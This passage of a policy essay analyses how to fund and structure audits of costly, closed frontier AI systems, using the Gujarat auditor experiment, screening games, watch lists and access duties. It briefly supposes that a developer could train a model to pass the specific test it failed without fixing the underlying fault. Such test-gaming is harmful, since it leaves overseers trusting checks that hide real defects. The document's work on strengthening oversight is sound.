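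The committee listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in British policy. EU law goes somewhat further, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Commission can learn of a model before its release. But according to the preamble to the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to develop its successor might claim this exemption. The Commission could object that the model was essential to a later product, and the two sides would have to settle whether the AI Office could examine it.

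## Ways to keep costly systems from going unaudited

Extra money helps when an audit costs too much, and a legal duty to grant access helps when the developer refuses it. A system with both problems usually needs both remedies, so most proposals are only a partial solution. The remedy with the best evidence was used in audits of Indian factories, where changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent.

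### Making the developer pay

If developers pay for their own audits, the auditor's budget no longer limits which systems it can examine, so the second step of the argument, that the budget is too small, no longer applies. If a law also specifies who must have an audit, the third step no longer applies either, because the auditor doesn't choose its targets by yield per dollar.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The act selects these services by their number of users, so being expensive to audit doesn't exempt them. Each service chooses its own auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to ten consecutive years of auditing the same service.

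The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies a similar idea to the leading AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

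The accord set no dates. The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord could bring outside auditors to six companies even if their systems are costly to examine, but those auditors may not examine the systems. Under the accord's text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without learning that the procedure misses a dangerous ability. The White House's later statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, gives the auditor the broader job of monitoring "model safety", so the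 scope of the audits depends largely on the contracts.

The auditors will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies will write those standards. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) argues that outside audits need credible standards, and that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility. The accord creates no legal duty, so a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, risks only its reputation.

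### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An auditor that depends on the audited company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

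Rules against dishonest auditing already existed. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what it cost to take and analyse the required samples. Auditors and factories said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. Many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

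The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a reformed system:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lottery |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
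| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The researchers checked the auditors' honesty by sending engineers to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Firms that audited factories under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better group of auditors.

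About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 factories. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest factories had cut emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits thus changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. The White House accord doesn't provide for such consequences.

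The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a factory could bribe an auditor however well the pool paid. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks.

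In Gujarat, limiting auditors to three years with one client didn't keep them honest, so Europe's ten-year limit is unlikely to do much by itself. A stronger arrangement would have companies pay into a pool and a public body assign the auditors. Just Security proposes an industry-supported fund of this general kind for overseeing technology companies, citing the weakness of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions but gets all its money from Meta.

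Such a pool would reduce what a public auditor has to spend. In the earlier example of 27 developers, auditing every system once costs 270. If the developers paid for this, the public auditor would only have to repeat a fifth of the work, at a cost of about 54. That is less than the 67.5 it would need to deter everyone with its own random audits, and every system would be examined. A budget of 15 would still be too small unless the auditor repeated only a few tests from each audit.

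AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings. Engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments at the same outlet as the auditor, so a large difference suggested that the auditor had lied. Two honest AI auditors may disagree because they used different software around the model or because the developer changed the model between their visits. There are also only a few organisations that can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of them already work with its developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

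### Screening cheaply before a full audit

An auditor can lower the average cost of covering a system by screening it cheaply first and doing a full audit only if something looks wrong. This addresses the fourth step of the argument, that costly systems yield less per dollar, because the auditor spends large sums only where a violation is more likely.

*The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, AAAI 2026) analyses a two-stage game. The auditor announces its plan, and an opponent picks one target to attack. In the first stage, the auditor cheaply investigates some targets, which may produce clues such as an odd answer from an employee. Clues are more likely at the target under attack, but an investigation can also miss an attack or raise a false alarm. In the second stage, the auditor uses a separate budget to audit some targets, guided by the clues.

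Finding the best plan is hard because every combination of clues could call for a different response. Liu and Shen therefore restricted the auditor to plans in which the decision about each target depends only on that target's clue. They proved that it is then optimal to audit every target that shows a clue. The auditor also needn't screen the target it expects the opponent to choose. Screening helps mainly by making the other targets cheaper to cover, which leaves more money for that one.

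In one set of simulations, an auditor had a budget of 5 for auditing 50 targets and only 0.1 for screening them. This small addition made the auditor considerably better off when screening was cheap and accurate. In another set, an auditor without a screening stage needed a larger total budget to do equally well, and screening always saved more money than was spent on it.

The idea also works against independent developers. In the example, deterring a frontier developer requires auditing a quarter of its releases at 100 each, or 25 a year. Suppose a screen costs 10, raises an alarm for half of violations and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of compliant releases. An auditor that can commit to a plan screens half of the developer's releases at random and audits whenever there is an alarm. A violation then leads to an audit with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is just enough to deter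 the developer. When the developer complies, the plan costs

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 7.5

a year instead of 25. The budget of 15 is now enough to deter both frontier developers, and the remaining harm falls from 610 to 120.

Whether screening helps depends on how well the screen finds faults in costly systems. Suppose it flags only 10 per cent of frontier violations. Even if the auditor screened every release, a violation would have only a 0.1 probability of leading to an audit, so the developer would always violate. The auditor could make up the difference by also auditing one in six of the releases that pass the screen, but the plan would then cost about 31 a year. It would do better to drop the screen and spend 25 on random audits.

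Screens for AI systems are likely to work worst on the systems that are most expensive to audit. The UK institute found that short tests underestimate the newest models most, and an auditor who can only use a closed model through an interface can't see much of what they would want to know about it. In Liu and Shen's simulations, a target's audit cost is unrelated to how well the screen works on it, so their results don't show what happens when the screen is worst at the most expensive targets. Auditors could find out by fully auditing some systems that passed the screen.

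### Reserving part of the budget

An auditor can also reserve part of its budget for audits chosen without regard to expected yield. It could guarantee audits of the systems that could do the most harm, which would directly prevent the argument's fifth step, that costly systems go unaudited. The EU already uses a computing threshold to single out such models, though it imposes duties and supervision on them rather than a fixed number of audits. The auditor could also choose some systems at random, as the US Internal Revenue Service does with tax returns in its research program.

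Random audits can show an auditor how many faults it misses in systems it doesn't suspect. If it examines only suspicious systems, it learns just how often its suspicions are right. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) studies a related problem in policing, where officers collect data mostly where they already patrol. If police ignore this effect, they may patrol traditionally high-crime neighbourhoods too heavily and in some cases do no better than they would without using data.

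If auditors choose AI systems by past findings, a costly system that nobody has examined could stay at the bottom of the list because it has no findings against it. Choosing a few systems regardless of their record would give unexamined ones a chance of being audited.

Wanting information can also help an auditor keep its promise to audit. An auditor that only wants to find violations is tempted to stop once developers comply, but wanting data as well gives it another reason to continue. In *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), this motive keeps inspectors vigilant and lowers the rate of violations. Audits funded by a reserved budget may therefore deter violations as well as measure them.

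Random audits can reveal little about how common violations are because there are so few frontier developers. If three randomly chosen releases are all clean, the true violation rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Twelve clean audits would lower this limit to 22 per cent. But each audit also shows whether the cheap screen missed something, and one serious miss would be enough reason to distrust a clean screening result for similar models.

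A reserve can fail because it's too small. Reserving a fifth of an annual budget of 15 sets aside 3 a year, enough for one frontier audit every 33 years. For expensive systems, guaranteeing a number of audits makes more sense than reserving a percentage of the budget. The guarantee also has to specify how deep the audits must be, or an auditor short of money could meet it with quick tests.

### Changing what auditors are rewarded for

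The third and fourth steps of the argument depend on how auditors measure success. In the 27-developer example, an auditor that counted violations never audited the frontier systems, while one that counted harm spent its whole budget on them. A funder could therefore change which systems an auditor examines by asking for a different measure.

A funder can give more credit for difficult audits, as the American workplace safety agency did, though its figures showed no sign that the extra credit led to more of them. It can also reward audits according to the harm they are likely to prevent, but someone has to estimate that harm. A third option, suggested by the Gujarat experiment, is to reward accuracy. Auditors there gained only when their measurements agreed with those of the engineers who repeated them, regardless of how many violations they reported.

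A reward for accuracy has to count the faults an auditor misses. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a pair of AI models to write code and check it, they gave each outcome of a simplified version of the task a value that reflected what a human supervisor would want:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct work that the auditor leaves alone | 1.0 |
| Faulty work that the auditor flags | 0.5 |
| Correct work that the auditor wrongly flags | −0.3 |
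| Faulty work that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

On this scale, a correct answer is worth twice as much as a caught mistake, whereas an auditor paid for each finding would earn nothing when the work was correct. The scale measures what outcomes are worth to the supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues set the rewards separately, choosing them to encourage the behaviour that would be most valuable to the supervisor. A funder of human auditors could account for missed faults by checking, a year or two later, which serious faults had come to light in systems the auditor had passed. This would work for common faults but not for rare disasters, because most careless auditors would be lucky enough to avoid one.

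Better rewards don't make a small budget any larger, however, and the auditor that counted harm still deterred nobody.

### Sharing records and lowering the cost of each audit

Cheaper audits reduce the large cost differences between systems and ease the pressure on limited budgets. The easiest way to save money is to stop paying for the same test several times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist may each run nearly the same tests on the same model. They usually publish only a final score, so others can't build on the detailed results.

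Every Eval Ever, a project run by a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for test results. Its tools convert records from popular testing software and check that they are complete. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results. If one group shares the full record of a $9,500 run of PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce research papers, another group can spend its money on new variations instead of repeating the run.

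According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This is doubtful for agent tests, because using a result twice halves its cost per user, while choosing tasks carefully already cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more plausible for tests in which a model trains other models, since there is no general way to shorten those. The two savings also multiply, so if two groups share the result of a shortened agent test, each pays between a quarter and a seventh of the original price.

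Shared records can't replace new audits. A result goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and one group's mistake can spread to everyone who relies on its record. Publishing full records may also reveal the test questions, which developers could then train on. Auditors would still have to keep some tests private and repeat a sample of the shared ones, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings.

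A funder can also pay for queries to expensive models. This mainly helps university groups, since computing is a small part of a state institute's audit costs. Public or pooled funding is better than free access from the developer being audited, because the developer can withdraw that access after an unwelcome finding.

### Legal protection and duties to give access

Many developers forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, which auditors may need to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. It also asks developers not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to allow independent review of suspensions.

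A safe harbour costs almost nothing and removes a legal risk that is greatest for people without lawyers. It also makes it harder for a developer to use its terms of service to make its own systems more expensive to audit. But someone has to decide who is acting in good faith, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour also protects only the testing that outsiders can already do. It doesn't give them access to a model's parameters or to unreleased models.

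A duty to give access, such as the one the EU's AI Office can enforce with fines, goes further by opening closed models to auditors. The United States has so far relied on agreement. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before a developer releases them to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The review is voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out, so a developer that wants to hide a problem can still refuse.

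Access duties help even an auditor with plenty of money, so they address a different obstacle from the one in the six-step argument. But they can still fail for lack of money. Thirty days with a frontier model is of little use to an agency with no specialists free that month, and a longer review costs both sides more.

### Raising penalties and watching repeat offenders

Higher penalties reduce the share of releases an auditor has to examine, so a small budget can deter more developers. They counter the sixth step of the argument, that developers take less care when they expect auditors to skip them. The effect is greatest when the auditor can commit to its audit rate.

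Most laws cap the fine, however. At the EU AI Act's limit of 3 per cent of turnover, a company with a turnover of €40 billion risks at most €1.2 billion. If it would gain €400 million by skipping its safety tests, auditing 25 per cent of its releases is enough to deter it, provided that an audit also prevents the gain. If releasing a model ahead of its rivals is worth €3.6 billion, the auditor would have to examine 75 per cent. The cap grows with the company's turnover but not with the value of the violation, so fines deter least when developers are in a close race.

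Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how a regulator can get more compliance from a capped fine by taking account of a firm's record. He wanted to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups and inspects one more often. A firm that breaks the rules moves to that group and can leave it by passing an inspection.

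In the inspection game, a developer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if the auditor catches it. The auditor can afford to examine 10 per cent of releases. If it examines every developer's releases at that rate, all developers violate every time. Suppose it instead examines 7.5 per cent of releases from developers in good standing and 15 per cent from those on a watch list, still averaging 10 per cent overall.

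Both rates are below the 25 per cent needed to deter a violation by itself. But violating is worth 0.7 per release to a developer in good standing and only 0.4 to one on the list. A developer on the list can return to good standing only if an audit finds that it has complied. One that always violates ends up on the list permanently and earns 0.4 per release. One that complies only while on the list spends a third of its time there and earns an average of about 0.47. The second strategy is better for a developer that cares almost as much about future releases as about the current one. Such a developer therefore complies a third of the time instead of never, without extra audits or higher fines.

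This method suits AI in some ways, because a few developers release models repeatedly and are easy to track. But in the example it never produces full compliance, since developers obey only to regain the chance to violate the rules. It also depends on catching a first violation, so a developer whose systems are too expensive to examine, or too closed to examine well, can violate for years and remain in good standing.

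The European Commission also treats some developers differently, based on whether they signed its voluntary code of practice rather than on audits. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and that they can count on "increased trust". To create the incentive Harrington described, the Commission would have to withdraw that trust when it found a violation.

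### Why a little more money may not help

Raising a binding budget is the most obvious remedy, but in the example with 27 developers, extra money sometimes deterred no additional developers until the budget reached the next threshold. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, found another kind of threshold, which arises because a firm can change its misconduct after the regulator has caught it.

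In one model, a regulator first commits to a detection technology, and a firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the harmful conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because penalties are limited, three outcomes are possible. The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator detects it and then stop, or keep redesigning.

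A simplified version with invented numbers shows why extra monitoring can be wasted. Suppose a violation earns the firm 1 a month until the regulator detects it, the fine is 2 and a redesign costs 1. If the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the violation each month, detection takes ten months on average. Each redesign then earns the firm 10 and costs it 3, including the next fine, so the firm keeps redesigning.

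| Monthly chance of detection | What the firm does | Cases per year | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Redesigns every time | 1.2 | Without end |
| 20% | Redesigns every time | 2.4 | Without end |
| 40% | Violates once, then stops | One in total | 2.5 months on average |
| 60% | Complies | None | No harm |

Doubling the chance of detection from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the number of cases but leaves the harm unchanged. The regulator appears twice as productive, so a funder might conclude the money was well spent. Harm falls only when the chance of detection exceeds a third, because a redesign then costs more than it earns.

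If AI makes redesign cheaper, the threshold rises. It would be 40 per cent if redesign cost 0.5 instead of 1. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* describes companies that use algorithms to change how they fix prices while keeping the prices just as high. An AI developer could likewise train a model to pass the specific test it had failed without fixing the underlying fault.

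Jin and colleagues also considered regulators that use AI to flag possible violations but need people to review them. If reviewers are already fully occupied, false alarms take time away from real cases, so reducing false alarms can matter as much as improving detection. An AI institute could face this problem if it buys more computing without hiring specialists, or if it uses a cheap screen that raises many false alarms.

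The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured where such a threshold lies for AI developers. Where developers cut corners by degrees, or where an audit leads to a lasting repair, each extra audit can reduce harm, so small increases can still help. But funders shouldn't expect benefits in proportion to spending or judge an increase by the number of cases it produces.

### What each remedy does for costly and closed systems

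A large open-weight model is costly to evaluate but not closed, while a cheap commercial chatbot is closed but not costly to evaluate. The leading companies' best models are often both costly to evaluate and closed.

| Remedy | Costly but open | Closed but cheap to query | Costly and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Removes the cost from the auditor's budget | Can include inside access, if the contract allows it | Helps most, provided that someone else chooses the auditor |
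| Cheap screening | Saves money if the screen is good | Finds only what shows through the interface | Likely to miss faults |
| Reserved coverage | Guarantees an audit if the reserve covers its full price | Guarantees only outside testing | Needs a large reserve and permission |
| Better rewards for auditors | Draws attention to harmful systems | Does the same, but gives no access | Can draw attention without enough money to deter |
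| Shared records and funded queries | Lower the computing bill | Save little | Lower one part of the cost |
| Safe harbour | Rarely needed | Protects outside testing | Protects outside testing |
| Duty to give access | Rarely needed, except for documents | Removes the main obstacle | Leaves the cost |
| Higher penalties and watch lists | Lower the audit rate needed | Work if refusing access also brings a penalty | Work only if audits can detect violations |
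| Bigger budget | Helps once it passes the threshold | Buys more queries but no inside access | Helps only together with access |
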